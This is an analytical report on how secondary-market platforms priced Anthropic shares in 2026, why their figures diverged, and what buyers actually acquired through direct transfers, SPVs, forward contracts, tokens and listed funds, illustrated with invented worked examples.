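At April's prices, a preferred share in Anthropic was therefore probably worth only slightly more than a common one. Anthropic's valuation would be overstated by much less than Gornall and Strebulaev found for the average unicorn, unless the company had given investors other substantial protections that Forge does not list.

For secondary quotes, the error would mostly be in the opposite direction, because applying the price of common stock to every share slightly undervalues the preferred stock, and so the company. Differences in share rights therefore cannot explain why April's secondary valuations were so far above the Series G valuation.

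## How do the platforms calculate their prices, and why did they disagree?

Caplight, Forge, Hiive and Morningstar each reduce a handful of trades, offers and funding rounds to a single price per share. They use different inputs and weights, and none publishes enough for an outsider to repeat the whole calculation. Anthropic's last funding round had priced a share at $259.14, while the bids and asks reported on 23 April 2026 were between $655 and $784. A method based mostly on the round would therefore give less than half the price of one based on the latest orders.

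### Caplight: a smooth curve through trades and orders

Caplight (2025), announcing a US patent on its method, describes its MarketPrice figure as an estimate made from secondary-market transactions. It says investors and brokers use the estimate to judge the price at which a trade would go through. The patent's title includes the word "interpolated". Interpolation fills in values between known points, so Caplight can give a price for a day when nobody traded.

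Morningstar (2026), which uses Caplight's data in its own prices, gives the fullest public account of Caplight's inputs. It lists closed trades, bids and asks, funding rounds, "price events" and comparable public companies. Caplight filters these data and adjusts the prices of closed trades for SPV fees. It then smooths the result with a thin plate regression spline, a statistical technique for fitting a curve that can bend but avoids sharp turns. A single odd trade therefore moves the estimate only a little, but the estimate may lag when the price really does jump.

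More than 60 brokers and institutional investors were supplying data to Caplight by July 2023, according to its *Pre-IPO Secondary Market Update 2023YTD* (2023). Of the closed trades they reported in the second quarter of that year, 58% were in common stock and 19% were in preferred. The contributors did not disclose the share class for the rest. A single Caplight price can therefore mix different classes of share. It can also be far from the price in the last funding round. In March 2023, the median Caplight price across 47 companies was 49% below the last-round price.

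SEDA runs a service that passes Caplight's data on to blockchain applications. According to its documentation, *Caplight*, the service updates every four hours. Each update includes a standard error (a measure of how uncertain the price is), the number of days since the last data point, the number of data points in the past six months, and the balance between bids and asks. The sample record shows a price of $15.90 with a standard error of $1.35, based on 12 data points in six months, the latest ten days old. Caplight has not published these details for its $688 billion estimate of Anthropic, or said how much weight it gives each type of input.

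### Forge Price: funding rounds, trades and indications of interest

Forge calculates the Forge Price once a day for about 200 companies. It uses secondary trades from its own platform and some from others. It takes funding-round prices from companies' certificates of incorporation, the legal filings that set out the terms of each class of share. It also uses indications of interest, which are the bids and asks on its own marketplace.

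A model then combines the three according to a "hierarchy" of sources and how recent each input is. Forge does not publish the hierarchy or any weights, so an outsider cannot tell whether a two-month-old funding round counts for more than a bid placed yesterday. It also names no rules for excluding orders.

According to its guide to pricing signals, Forge shows users the Forge Price alongside the highest bid, the lowest ask and the last matched price, which is the price of the latest completed trade on the platform. Some customers can also see an average of all closed trades over the past 90 days, with larger trades counting for more. Forge says the Forge Price often differs from the last closed trade, for example because the trade came before a new funding round or because bids and asks have moved since. By this account, a change in bids or asks should move the Forge Price even when no new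 trade has closed.

### Hiive: a weighted average with three exclusions

Hiive averages matches, bids and listings, giving matches the most weight and listings the least, but it does not publish the weights themselves. It publishes three exclusions, more than Forge does.

Hiive leaves out bids and listings that differ greatly from its most recent average. It also ignores bids on listings that the seller withdrew within an hour of posting, and standing bids and listings less than 12 hours old. The last two rules make it harder to move the price with orders that traders don't intend to honor.

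Hiive tests each new order against its own previous average, so its outlier rule slows a sudden rise at first and later excludes low orders that would pull the price back down. Suppose the average is $300 and Hiive drops any order more than 50% away from it, a threshold invented for this example. A serious bid of $500 would not count. Once other orders had lifted the average to $400, the same bid would count, but an ask of $190 would not. Hiive does not say what threshold it uses.

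Hiive also relies on users to describe what they are trading, including the type of share. Its prices are "per share/unit", so they can include units of a fund as well as shares. On a day when Hiive still listed the Series G as Anthropic's last round, its page showed a price of $1,302.65 and 33 live orders, though Hiive described the stock as more liquid than most.

### Morningstar: one price from two data firms

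Morningstar's consolidated price combines daily prices from Caplight and Zanbato; Morningstar does not collect trades itself. Zanbato calculates its price from completed trades and current bids and asks, mostly between institutions. It also scores its confidence in each price from 1 to 10, based on the number, age and size of trades, the gap between bids and asks, and the balance of the order book. Morningstar describes this score but does not use it in any of the calculation steps it publishes.

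To combine the two prices, Morningstar uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating something from noisy measurements. The filter starts each day with yesterday's estimate and moves it part of the way towards the new prices. With a single source, the rule would be:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (new price − old estimate)

K is a number between 0 and 1, equal to P ÷ (P + R), where P is the uncertainty in the old estimate and R is the noise in the source. A noisy source has a large R and therefore a small K, so its price moves the estimate less. Morningstar treats the source with the steadier daily changes as less noisy. It recalculates these settings over a rolling six-month window and gives recent days the most weight.

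Morningstar illustrates its method with invented prices from two firms, one steady and one erratic. The first estimate is $101, halfway between the firms' prices of $100 and $102. On the second day, the steady firm gives $101 and the erratic firm $104. The estimate rises by only 50 cents, to $101.50, even though the erratic firm's price is $3 above the old estimate. By the sixth day, the firms' prices are $105 and $110, and the consolidated price is $105.50, compared with a simple average of $107.50.

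This approach works well when the erratic source is wrong. But when prices rise quickly, the first source to react may look erratic, and the filter will then favor the slower one. Morningstar's $556.6 billion value for Anthropic on 31 March could have been too low for this reason, but checking this would require the two firms' daily prices.

Morningstar says its method excludes funding rounds organized by the company, but it lists funding rounds among Caplight's inputs, so they may still affect the result indirectly. Neither firm adjusts its price for preferred shareholders' right to be paid first.

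### One invented order book, three prices

This example applies simplified versions of three pricing methods to an invented company with invented orders. The weights are also invented, because the platforms keep theirs private. The company sold new shares at $100 two months ago. One existing share sold for $110 a month ago and another for $180 today. There are three bids and two asks.

| Invented data | Price | Caplight-style | Forge-style | Hiive-style |
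|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round, 60 days ago | $100 | On the trend line | 50% | Not an input |
| Trade, 30 days ago | $110 | On the trend line | Replaced by newer trade | Replaced by newer trade |
| Trade, today | $180 | On the trend line | 30% | 50% |
| Bid, 3 days old | $160 | Left out for simplicity | Not the highest bid | 15% |
| Bid, 2 days old | $180 | Left out for simplicity | Not the highest bid | 15% |
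| Bid, 2 hours old | $210 | Left out for simplicity | 10% | Excluded, too new |
| Ask, 5 days old | $220 | Left out for simplicity | 10% | 20% |
| Ask, 4 days old | $400 | Left out for simplicity | Not the lowest ask | Excluded, outlier |
| **Resulting price** | | **$170** | **$147** | **$185** |

The Caplight-style price comes from a straight line, the simplest smooth trend, fitted to the round and the two trades. Today the line is at $170, below the newest trade, because the two older prices pull it down. The Forge-style price is the sum of $50 from the round, $54 from today's trade and $43 from the best bid and ask. The Hiive-style price is the sum of $90 from today's trade, $51 from the two older bids and $44 from the lower ask.

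With one billion shares, the three methods would value the same company on the same day at $147 billion, $170 billion and $185 billion. The highest is 26% above the lowest.

Small changes in the hidden rules can affect a price more than the choice of method. Caplight uses bids and asks, and adding the midpoint of the best bid and ask to the trend line as a fourth point would raise its price to about $190, above the Hiive-style price. The Hiive-style price would be $207 without the exclusions. The Forge-style price would be $102 if the round counted for 98% of it, and today's trade and the best orders for 1% each.

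The last variant looks much like Anthropic's Forge Price on 30 April, which was also 2% above the last round.

### Forge's $1 trillion and Forge's $388 billion

On 23 April, Forge's chief executive, Kelly Rodriques, gave Anthropic's valuation as $1 trillion. That was about 2.6 times the valuation Forge published for 30 April, when the Forge Price was $264.57.

The simplest explanation is that Rodriques was describing live orders, while the Forge Price comes from a model. Forge's guides give this some support, because they treat bids, asks, completed trades and the Forge Price as separate signals. Forge also warns that people may not be able to buy or sell at the Forge Price. Other offers reported on 23 April valued Anthropic at $960 billion to $1.15 trillion, which suggests that there were orders at around $1 trillion. But Rodriques did not say which signal he meant.

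This explanation is also incomplete. The Forge Price takes bids and asks into account, so orders at a $1 trillion valuation, or about $682 a share, should have raised it. If it were a simple weighted average of the Series G price and orders at $682, a Forge Price of $264.57 would give the orders a weight of just 1.3%. The actual model is surely more complicated, but the new orders evidently had almost no effect.

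This may be because Forge's model gives heavy weight to the last funding round. Forge does not confirm this, but its prices for other companies suggest it. At the end of October 2026, its page on Anthropic also listed Forge Prices for seven other companies in the same sector. Two of them, for the AI search company Perplexity and the software company DataRobot, exactly matched the price in each company's last round, at $106.90 and $4.21. According to Forge's notes, Perplexity's price rose 54% in its latest change, and DataRobot's rose 485%. The model probably adopted the round prices directly, since it would be unlikely to match them to the cent otherwise.

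A Forge Price can move away from the price of the last funding round. The other five Forge Prices all differed from it, in the case of the data company Dataminr by 83%. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's Forge Price was $162.15, which was 2.9 times the Series E price from six months before, and its implied valuation was $177.8 billion. Dividing that valuation by the price gives the Series E share count, so Forge had apparently not yet processed the Series F, which it dates to two days earlier. The model could therefore follow a large rise in Anthropic's value even when its latest funding data was old.

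In April 2026, the last round was much more recent. The Series G was eleven weeks old, and Forge's *Browse companies with a new funding round* lists another round on 24 April, which raised $10 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. The date and amount match Google's investment, which Google and Anthropic had agreed at February's valuation. A model that favors recent rounds would therefore have included a new round at the old price, dated six days before 30 April. The last round is the best-supported explanation for the low Forge Price, although the evidence is indirect.

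A shortage of trades probably contributed, since the Forge Price can be based on very few inputs. Direct sales also take weeks to complete, so one that closed on 30 April would have had its price agreed in the first half of March, well before anyone was quoting $1 trillion. In July, the broker Glen Anderson said that Anthropic trades were rare because hardly anyone was selling (Quartz, 2026). Neither Forge nor Quartz gives the number of Anthropic trades that Forge counted in April. There were plenty of bids, so a lack of trades could hold the price down only if the model gave bids little weight.

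The rules on company approval could have made trades even scarcer. Forge says it arranges sales only with the company's explicit approval. The largest sale that Anthropic is known to have approved that spring was the staff tender, probably at about $259 a share. Counting it would have kept the Forge Price close to the round's price. But no Forge document says that the model includes the tender or leaves out unapproved trades, and Forge also uses data from other platforms, whose trades it did not arrange.

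Approval rules explain even less about why Forge's and Hiive's prices differed. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reports that both companies said they handled only transfers approved by the issuer. Anthropic had named both in its public warning, and Forge was asking to be taken off the list. If both platforms followed the same rule, the rule alone cannot explain why one price was $264.57 and the other about $900. It could still have affected them unequally, because Hiive counts matches, which can be made before Anthropic decides whether to approve a transfer and may never become completed sales.

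Forge may also have had doubts about its own figure. The listing that shows the 24 April round marks Anthropic's Forge Price as "Not available". Forge must have compiled this listing after that date, and probably before it added the Series H in late May. Forge gives no reason, and by the end of October it was showing no Forge Price for OpenAI either. Forge's *A clear vantage point in private market pricing* promotes the Forge Price as more up to date than the last funding round's price, but for Anthropic the two were almost the same at the end of April.

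The Next Web reported a valuation of $880 billion for OpenAI on Forge, slightly above the valuation in its recent funding round, although many bids were lower. A model tied to that round would produce such a figure. Forge may have been comparing an order-based figure for Anthropic with a model-based figure for OpenAI, which would have made Anthropic's lead look larger or smaller than it was. Published sources don't show whether it did.

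### Caplight's $469 and Hiive's $900

The gap between Caplight and Hiive is harder to explain, because neither price was close to the February round. Hiive's price of about $900 a share in the week of 23 April was 92% above the $469 implied by Caplight's estimate of 14 April.

Three months earlier, the two firms' prices had apparently been close, at roughly $290. Hiive's January price was about $289, and Caplight's works out to $268 using the Series G share count, or $303 using the smaller count from the Series F.

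Smalera (2026) casts doubt on that starting point. In *What Anthropic's $350B round means for secondary pricing*, he wrote on 20 January that Caplight data had put the shares at around $150 to $175 "before this round". He may have meant the last months of 2025, before news of the round became public. If he meant January, Caplight's price had risen by at least 168% by mid-April, not 75%, and the two firms' prices were different at the start.

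The nine days between the two April reports explain only a small part of the gap. At the average pace of Caplight's three-month rise, its price would have risen about 6% in nine days, to $496. At Hiive's faster pace, it would have reached $525. Prices may have been rising even faster in April, since Caplight's estimate for the 14th was 24% above Morningstar's for 31 March. At that pace, Caplight's price would have reached $537. These increases would account for 6% to 16% of the $431 gap. To close the gap, the price would have had to rise 7.5% a day for nine days.

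Caplight's later figures are also evidence against a sudden jump to $900. Quartz reports that Caplight valued Anthropic at $1.2 trillion in July, which is $733 a share using the Series H share count and $818 using the older, smaller count. Both are below the roughly $900 that Hiive's price had reached eleven weeks earlier.

Ordinary statistical error is unlikely to explain the difference either. In SEDA's sample record, the standard error is 8.5% of the price. The same percentage error on Anthropic's $688 billion would give a likely range of roughly $570 billion to $800 billion, well below the $1.32 trillion implied by Hiive's price.

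Most of the gap must therefore come from the inputs and how the two firms treat them. One difference is delay. If Hiive's price rose at a steady rate from January, it passed $469 in early March, about six weeks before Caplight published its estimate. A direct sale takes about that long to complete, so if Caplight relied mainly on closed trades and dated them by completion, its estimate would reflect prices agreed around the start of March. Together with the nine days, this delay could in principle explain the whole gap.

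Delay probably explains less than that, because Caplight also uses current bids and asks. The effect of a simple delay should also have disappeared by July, unless the market had fallen in the meantime. It may have, since Series H investors paid only $589.01 a share in late May.

The other main difference is what each platform counts as a price. Hiive gives most weight to matches, including some that later fail. When shares are scarce and the company can refuse a sale, eager buyers may agree to very high prices in deals that never close. Caplight's data on closed trades exclude those deals. Caplight also removes SPV fees, while Hiive mentions no such adjustment, but fees alone could hardly double a price. The two firms may also have observed different traders, since Caplight collects data from brokers and institutions and Hiive uses orders on its own marketplace.

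The published material does not show how much of the remaining gap each cause explains. Working that out would require knowing how many of Hiive's April matches became completed sales, and the dates and prices of the trades behind Caplight's estimate. Caplight's data feed has fields for the age and number of its data points, but the April values for Anthropic are not public. Hiive's $900 is also a rounded figure from a summary of news coverage.

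## Why did the price rise so fast when so few holders were selling?

Caplight's estimate of Anthropic's value rose 75% in the three months to mid-April 2026, and Hiive's price for Anthropic shares more than tripled in the three months to late April. Anthropic's revenue was far higher by then, so each share was a claim on a bigger business. The shares were also hard to find, so buyers may have bid up the few on offer. Revenue growth can account for much of the rise, but how much depends on what buyers had already expected in February.

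### Did buyers pay more for each dollar of revenue?

On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It had been $14 billion on 12 February, when Anthropic announced its Series G, so it more than doubled in under eight weeks. The number of business customers spending over $1 million a year doubled in the same period, from 500 to 1,000. Jim VandeHei, chief executive of Axios, looked for a company in any industry that had grown this fast at this size without acquisitions, and found none.

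Dividing a valuation by run-rate revenue gives the price buyers paid for each dollar of yearly revenue.

| Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Series G, February: $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Caplight's estimate, 14 April: $688 billion | $30 billion | 23 |
| Offers for new shares, mid-April: $800 billion | $30 billion | 27 |
| Remark by Forge's chief executive, 23 April: $1 trillion | $30 billion | 33 |
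| Hiive's price, late April: $1.32 trillion | $30 billion | 44 |

On Caplight's estimate, buyers were paying less per dollar of revenue than the Series G investors had. The $800 billion offers were at the same multiple as the Series G, on about twice the revenue, and only the late-April prices were at a higher one. If the valuation had stayed at 27 times revenue, revenue growth alone would have raised it from $380 billion to $814 billion, accounting for 70% of the increase to $1 trillion.

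Revenue growth may explain more of the price increase than this, because revenue kept growing after 6 April. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, gives a run rate of $47 billion in late May. If revenue grew at a steady pace between those dates, the run rate on 23 April was about $35 billion. On that estimate, the $1 trillion quote was 29 times revenue, and revenue growth explains about 90% of the increase. Hiive's price was still 38 times revenue.

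A constant multiple overstates how much of the rise revenue can explain, though, because the Series G investors were already paying for future growth. Anthropic had told them that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. At that pace, the run rate would have grown from $14 billion to about $20 billion by 6 April, but it was actually 50% higher than that. Raising the February valuation by the same proportion gives only about $580 billion. To justify $1 trillion on revenue alone, a buyer had to believe that the faster growth would last.

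The February multiple is also uncertain because it depends on which revenue figure is used. News of a $350 billion valuation was out by 20 January, when the latest run rate Anthropic has published was the year-end figure of $9 billion. On that figure, the pre-money valuation was 39 times revenue, which is higher than the multiple implied by the $1 trillion quote.

### Was the $30 billion real?

*Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares* (Garfinkle, 2026) calls run-rate revenue "definitionally dicey" because it assumes the recent pace will hold. The technology writer Ed Zitron was very skeptical of the $30 billion figure, according to Willison.

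Later reports of actual revenue support the view that the run rate April buyers relied on was about right. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a summary of public reporting, gives revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026, or $19.2 billion at a yearly rate. If the run rate had risen in a straight line from $9 billion to $30 billion over the quarter, it would have averaged $19.5 billion. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic expected its first operating profit in the June quarter, on revenue of $10.9 billion, or $43.6 billion at a yearly rate. Most April buyers had neither the first-quarter revenue figure nor the June-quarter forecast.

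Some of the rise came before the announcement. On 1 April, five days earlier, Augment and Next Round were already receiving bids at about $600 billion. That was 43 times the February run rate, but only 20 times the run rate Anthropic then announced. Buyers may have expected the growth, since The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers as revenue hits $30 billion* (2026) puts the run rate at $19 billion to $20 billion between the two announcements. They may also have been bidding against each other for scarce shares.

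### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with strong hacking abilities. The company gave access only to selected researchers and organizations because it considered a public release too dangerous. The model therefore can't have added much revenue in April, but it could have raised expectations of future revenue. The American Bazaar quotes the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz calling it "a huge deal", but also reports that others suspected a bid for attention.

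The effect of Mythos on the price cannot be separated from that of the revenue announcement, which came one day earlier. Investors were also enthusiastic about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose run-rate revenue had more than doubled in the first six weeks of the year, to over $2.5 billion.

### How scarce were the shares?

Brokers described a market with many buyers, and Glen Anderson of Rainmaker Securities said in April that "there are almost no sellers," according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic nears $1 trillion valuation as secondary market demand surges*. Bradley Horowitz, a partner at Wisdom Ventures, which invested early in Anthropic, told Business Insider that offers arrived daily and that he barely opened the emails. Tom's Hardware quotes his explanation: "We are playing a long game."

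Employees who needed cash had also just had a chance to sell in the staff tender, which probably left fewer eager sellers for the rest of the month. Those who had declined to sell at a $350 billion valuation had little reason to hurry while quotes were rising every week. A higher price brings out more sellers in most markets, but holders who expect a rising price to keep rising may hold on to their shares.

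Anthropic could have eased the shortage by selling new shares. It resisted the $800 billion offers, although Bloomberg reported that it had not ruled out raising money in the coming months. Amazon and Google got new shares in April, but other investors had to buy from existing holders. Garfinkle reports that in late April the company gave investors 48 hours to submit the size of their offers for a new round. Clara Vydyanath, a former head of investments at Hiive, said she had never seen a company do this.

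Investors also had few substitutes for Anthropic shares. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, pointed out in April that the stock market offered hardly any direct way to bet on AI. That week, shares in Allbirds, a failed shoe business with little left but cash, rose fivefold after the company announced vague plans for AI data centers.

Very few shares seem to have changed hands. Zheng and Wilkins report that Caplight recorded $4.7 billion of trades across all companies over a year, and that the five most traded companies accounted for 42% of this. Anthropic's part of the total cannot have been more than about $2 billion, or 0.2% of a company worth $1 trillion. Caplight does not see every trade, and its total probably excludes the staff tender, which Zheng and Wilkins put at $5.5 billion. Even so, the holders of nearly all the shares did not take part in the trades that set the price.

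### Why the demand figures disagree

Demand is harder to measure than trading. On 1 April, Next Round gave a figure of $2 billion for demand, while Adam Crawley, co-founder of Augment, told Parmar that there was "essentially unlimited interest". In May, an unnamed market insider told Garfinkle that buyers with as much as $1 trillion could be competing for $30 billion to $50 billion of shares.

Caplight's figure is far lower. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million* that Caplight had seen about $1.5 billion of interest in Anthropic between the start of April and early September, less than Next Round alone claimed to have on one day.

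The two firms may count different things. For example, one may count committed orders and the other general interest. A buyer who contacts five brokers may also appear in five totals. Garfinkle notes that brokers offered the same blocks of shares repeatedly, and that demand could be overstated because nobody tracks the whole market. Christine Healey, who runs a brokerage, put demand at three to five times supply in September, but this was her impression.

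On one trading platform, sellers accounted for about four times as much activity in Anthropic as buyers in the first quarter of 2026, while other platforms reported record demand. Victoria (2026), in *Q1 2026 Update*, a newsletter from the Dubai-based platform LBXpro, reports that buyers' share of activity fell to 19%, from 45% in the previous quarter. Victoria still describes demand for Anthropic as strong compared with similar companies.

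Repeated listings of the same shares, or sellers asking more than anyone would pay, could explain some of this. The data also end in March, before the most extreme quotes. But they show that there were sellers in at least some places, and that shares can be scarce at prices buyers would accept even when many are offered for sale.

### Why OpenAI's shares did not rise too

Caplight counted five sellers of OpenAI shares for every buyer in the first quarter, whereas buyers had outnumbered sellers at the end of 2025, according to The Next Web. LBXpro's data closely match Caplight's in this case, as buyers accounted for 17% of activity in OpenAI shares, down from 68%.

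OpenAI also required shareholders to get its permission before selling, so transfer restrictions alone cannot explain why Anthropic's price rose. But the supply of shares differed, because OpenAI had just raised $122 billion by selling new ones. Parmar explains that existing investors often buy more shares in such a round to avoid offending the founders, then sell part of their holding on the secondary market. A large primary round can therefore meet demand for shares and also bring more sellers to the secondary market.

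OpenAI was also more expensive relative to its revenue. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Surpasses $30 Billion as Enterprise Demand Accelerates* puts OpenAI's run rate at roughly $24 billion at the end of March. Its $852 billion round valued it at about 36 times that, and bids at $765 billion valued it at 32 times. Bids for Anthropic at $600 billion were 20 times the run rate it announced a few days later. The two companies may have calculated their run rates differently, but the gap is large. Crawley said people were betting on Anthropic's valuation catching up with OpenAI's. At $1 trillion, Anthropic had caught up, and its multiple of 33 was close to OpenAI's.

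Parmar reports that Goldman Sachs charged clients its usual share of profits, often 15% to 20%, on Anthropic investments, while it and Morgan Stanley waived this fee for OpenAI. The difference seems to reflect stronger demand for Anthropic, though OpenAI said it had set up fee-free access through banks to compete with expensive brokers, so weak demand may not have been the only reason for the waiver.

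Demand for OpenAI shares recovered by July, after the company released new models and its coding tool gained users. Business Insider's *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets* reports that Caplight's valuation of OpenAI had risen 20% in three months, to $933 billion. Anthropic still had five prospective buyers for every two interested in OpenAI. Business Insider attributes that ratio to Anderson, while Quartz attributes it to Caplight's chief executive. OpenAI's recovery suggests that buyers responded to news about the businesses as well as to the number of shares available.

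### How the keenest buyers can set the price

Scarcity can raise a price even if the average investor's opinion does not change. The economist Edward Miller explained how in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977). Investors disagree about what a share is worth, and those who value it most buy it. On a stock exchange, pessimists can sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. If they cannot, they can only stay out, and their opinion has no further effect on the price.

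Suppose ten investors each want at most one share. They value it at $300, $350 and so on up to $750, with an average of $525. Sellers charge the highest price at which they can sell every share on offer.

| Situation | Price | Compared with average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Two shares for sale | $700 | 33% above |
| Six shares for sale | $500 | 5% below |
| Two shares for sale, opinions twice as far apart | $875 | 67% above |
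| Two shares for sale, each pessimist sells one borrowed share | $500 | 5% below |

With two shares for sale, the price is $700 and depends only on the two investors who value the shares most. If the investors' valuations were twice as far apart, the average would still be $525, but the price would rise to $875 because the two highest valuations would be higher. If short selling is possible, the four investors who value the share below $500 each borrow one and sell it. This increases the number of shares for sale to six and lowers the price from $700 to $500.

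In April, Anthropic met the conditions for a high price. Few shares were for sale, opinions about such a fast-growing company were bound to differ widely, and there was no practical way to borrow its shares to sell them short. Vydyanath, by then a partner at the investment firm Underline Capital, told Garfinkle in September that Anthropic felt overpriced and OpenAI underpriced. She could buy OpenAI shares, but the only way she could act on her view of Anthropic was to not buy its shares. Short selling OpenAI in the spring was just as impractical, but many more holders wanted to sell, so its market was more like the example with six shares for sale.

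Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia made the main reply to Miller in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information* (1987). They argue that rational buyers know the pessimists are missing and take this into account. In the example, the investor who values the share at $750 should realize that she is probably among the most optimistic, and lower her bid. If everyone does this, prices are not too high on average, although bad news takes longer to affect them. Evidence from listed companies gives Miller some support. In *Differences of Opinion and the Cross Section of Stock Returns* (2002), Karl Diether, Christopher Malloy and Anna Scherbina found that shares on which analysts disagreed more later earned lower returns.

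The reply holds only if buyers can judge how many others have looked at the price and declined, which was difficult when most bids were private. Garfinkle reports that many would-be buyers were family offices, which manage wealthy families' money, or similar investors, and that some had never bought private shares before. These buyers were less likely than experienced funds to make the allowance Diamond and Verrecchia describe.

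The offers for new shares give a rough idea of how much scarcity added to the price, because the investors making them were not competing for a few small blocks. By that measure, Caplight's mid-April estimate included no scarcity premium. By the end of the month, the $1 trillion quote was about 11% above the $900 billion valuation then under discussion, and Hiive's price was about 47% above it. These premiums could understate the effect of scarcity, because competition for places in the new round may also have raised the offers.

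## What did buyers actually acquire, and did Anthropic recognise it?

Someone who "bought Anthropic" in April 2026 could have received shares in her own name, units in a fund, a private contract or a crypto token. Only a direct transfer approved by Anthropic's board made her a shareholder. The other routes gave her a claim on someone else, and Anthropic says it does not recognize several of those routes.

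| Route | What the buyer owns | What it costs | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | Shares in her own name | Share price and a broker's fee | Anthropic refuses the transfer or buys the shares itself |
| SPV | Units in a vehicle with a claim on shares | Share price and fees on entry, each year and on profits | The vehicle has no valid claim on any shares |
| SPV that holds another SPV | Units in a vehicle that owns units in another | Share price and both vehicles' fees | Either vehicle |
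| Forward contract | A holder's promise to deliver shares or their value later | Agreed price and any broker's fee | The holder cannot or will not deliver |
| Token | Whatever the issuer's terms promise | Market price of the token | The issuer has too few shares behind it, or none |
| Listed fund | Shares in a fund with some exposure to Anthropic | Annual costs and any premium over the fund's assets | The premium disappears |

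### SPVs and forward contracts

The simplest SPV buys shares, later sells them, and divides the proceeds among its investors. Other SPVs own no shares and instead sign an agreement with an approved shareholder, who promises to pass on the gains. Axios reports that companies find such agreements nearly impossible to police. Some SPVs that claim access to Anthropic have filed with the SEC, but a filing does not show that Anthropic approved the purchase.

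Many SPVs have only bought into other SPVs that claim to hold the shares, according to ThePrint. Such chains formed after the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt. OnlyCFO, a newsletter on company finance, says FTX sold $1.3 billion of Anthropic stock, mostly to SPVs that apparently had Anthropic's consent. Many of those SPVs then sold interests to wealthy families and small investors, and some of those interests were resold through a third layer. The first SPV in such a chain may be a recognized shareholder even though Anthropic regards the later sales as void.

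In a forward contract, the buyer pays now and the holder promises to deliver the shares later, usually once they can be traded freely. Suppose a holder agreed in February to deliver a share for $259, and the share is worth $682 when delivery is due. If the contract is void, the holder can return the $259 and keep the share, which leaves him $423 better off than delivering it. If the share had fallen to $100, he would have delivered it. The buyer therefore bears the whole loss if the price falls, but may not get the gain if it rises. OnlyCFO expects some sellers to use Anthropic's rules to get out of contracts in this way. A holder can also go bankrupt or promise the same shares to two buyers.

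### What an SPV's fees add to the price

The fees on Anthropic SPVs are mostly private, but some comparable ones are public. In November, the brokerage JonesTrading offered shares expected from Anthropic's listing for the listing price plus a fee of 3% to 5%, according to *Anthropic Isn't Public Yet, but Access Already Comes With a Markup* (Lasmarias, 2026). No annual fee for an Anthropic SPV is public, so the example below assumes 2%, which is close to the management fees of two listed funds. The Fundrise Innovation Fund charges 1.85% (Fundrise, *The public ticker for private tech*), and Destiny Tech100 charges 2.18% (CEF Connect, *Destiny Tech100 Inc*).

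The example starts from $682 a share, equivalent to the $1 trillion valuation of 23 April. Each SPV charges 5% on entry, a 2% fee for one year and 20% of any gain over what its investors paid. The 20% matches the top of Goldman Sachs's usual range. The direct buyer pays a 3% broker's fee, the middle of Forge's range.

| Per share | Direct purchase | One SPV | SPV inside an SPV |
|---|---|---|---|
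| Share price | $682 | $682 | $682 |
| Fees before any profit share | $20 | $48 | $99 |
| Buyer's cost | $702 | $730 | $781 |
| Rise needed to break even | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Profit share if the share price doubles | None | $127 | $218 |
| Total cost if the share price doubles | $702 | $857 | $999 |
| Buyer's return if the share price doubles | 94% | 70% | 47% |

A buyer in a single SPV pays an effective price of $730 a share, equivalent to a valuation of $1.07 trillion. If the share price doubles, the manager takes another $127 a share, raising the effective price to $857 and the equivalent valuation to $1.26 trillion. With two layers of SPVs, the effective price is $999, 46% more than the seller received.

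Small print can raise these costs. If the SPV takes its 20% of any gain above $682 without first deducting the fees the investor has paid, the rise needed to break even goes from 7% to almost 9%. Each extra year adds two percentage points. An investor may have to wait well beyond the listing, because existing holders often cannot sell straight away.

### Tokens

PreStocks is a crypto platform that sells tokens tied to private start-ups. Its terms give buyers no equity or shareholder rights, and the company does not specify the structure behind its Anthropic token, according to *Anthropic Warns Tokenized Stocks Are Void amid Booming Trade in Pre-IPO Tokens* (2026). Buyers therefore cannot check what, if anything, links the token to a share.

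April coverage of Anthropic tokens put their price at about $1,065 each and the company's valuation at $1 trillion. These figures are inconsistent if one token stands for one share. At the Series G count of 1.466 billion shares, $1,065 per share implies a valuation of $1.56 trillion. At that price, a $1 trillion valuation would require 939 million shares, fewer than Anthropic had at its Series E in March 2025.

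A token may have represented more than one share, or the valuation may have come from another source, such as Forge, rather than from the token's price. If a token represented one share, its buyer paid 56% more than the $682 per share that a $1 trillion valuation implies.

The token's price was also unstable. Sun's *Anthropic warns investors to avoid certain secondary market sellers* reports that it fell by as much as 46%, to $762, after Anthropic published a warning in May. That implies an earlier price of about $1,410, or a valuation of almost $2.1 trillion on the Series G share count. Tradebytes (2026) gives the valuation on PreStocks' own dashboard as $1.5 trillion and the platform's total assets as about $23 million, which is small enough for a few traders to move the price.

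Crypto platforms also struggled to obtain shares when Anthropic listed. Binance Wallet could not meet demand for its tokenized version of the offering and promised customers refunds and free tokens, according to *Crypto platform's plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO comes up short* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

### Listed funds

Investors could also buy shares in a listed fund with some exposure to Anthropic, without needing Anthropic's approval. The Fundrise Innovation Fund, which trades in New York as VCX, had 21% of its money in Anthropic on 15 February, according to a company release carried by WBOC.

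Some of the fund's own holdings were indirect. Its three largest on 31 March were interests in other investment vehicles, according to Equibles, which compiles fund filings. The filing does not show which holdings contained Anthropic. The largest holding was 10.7% of net assets, so if Anthropic still made up about 21%, it must have been spread across at least two holdings.

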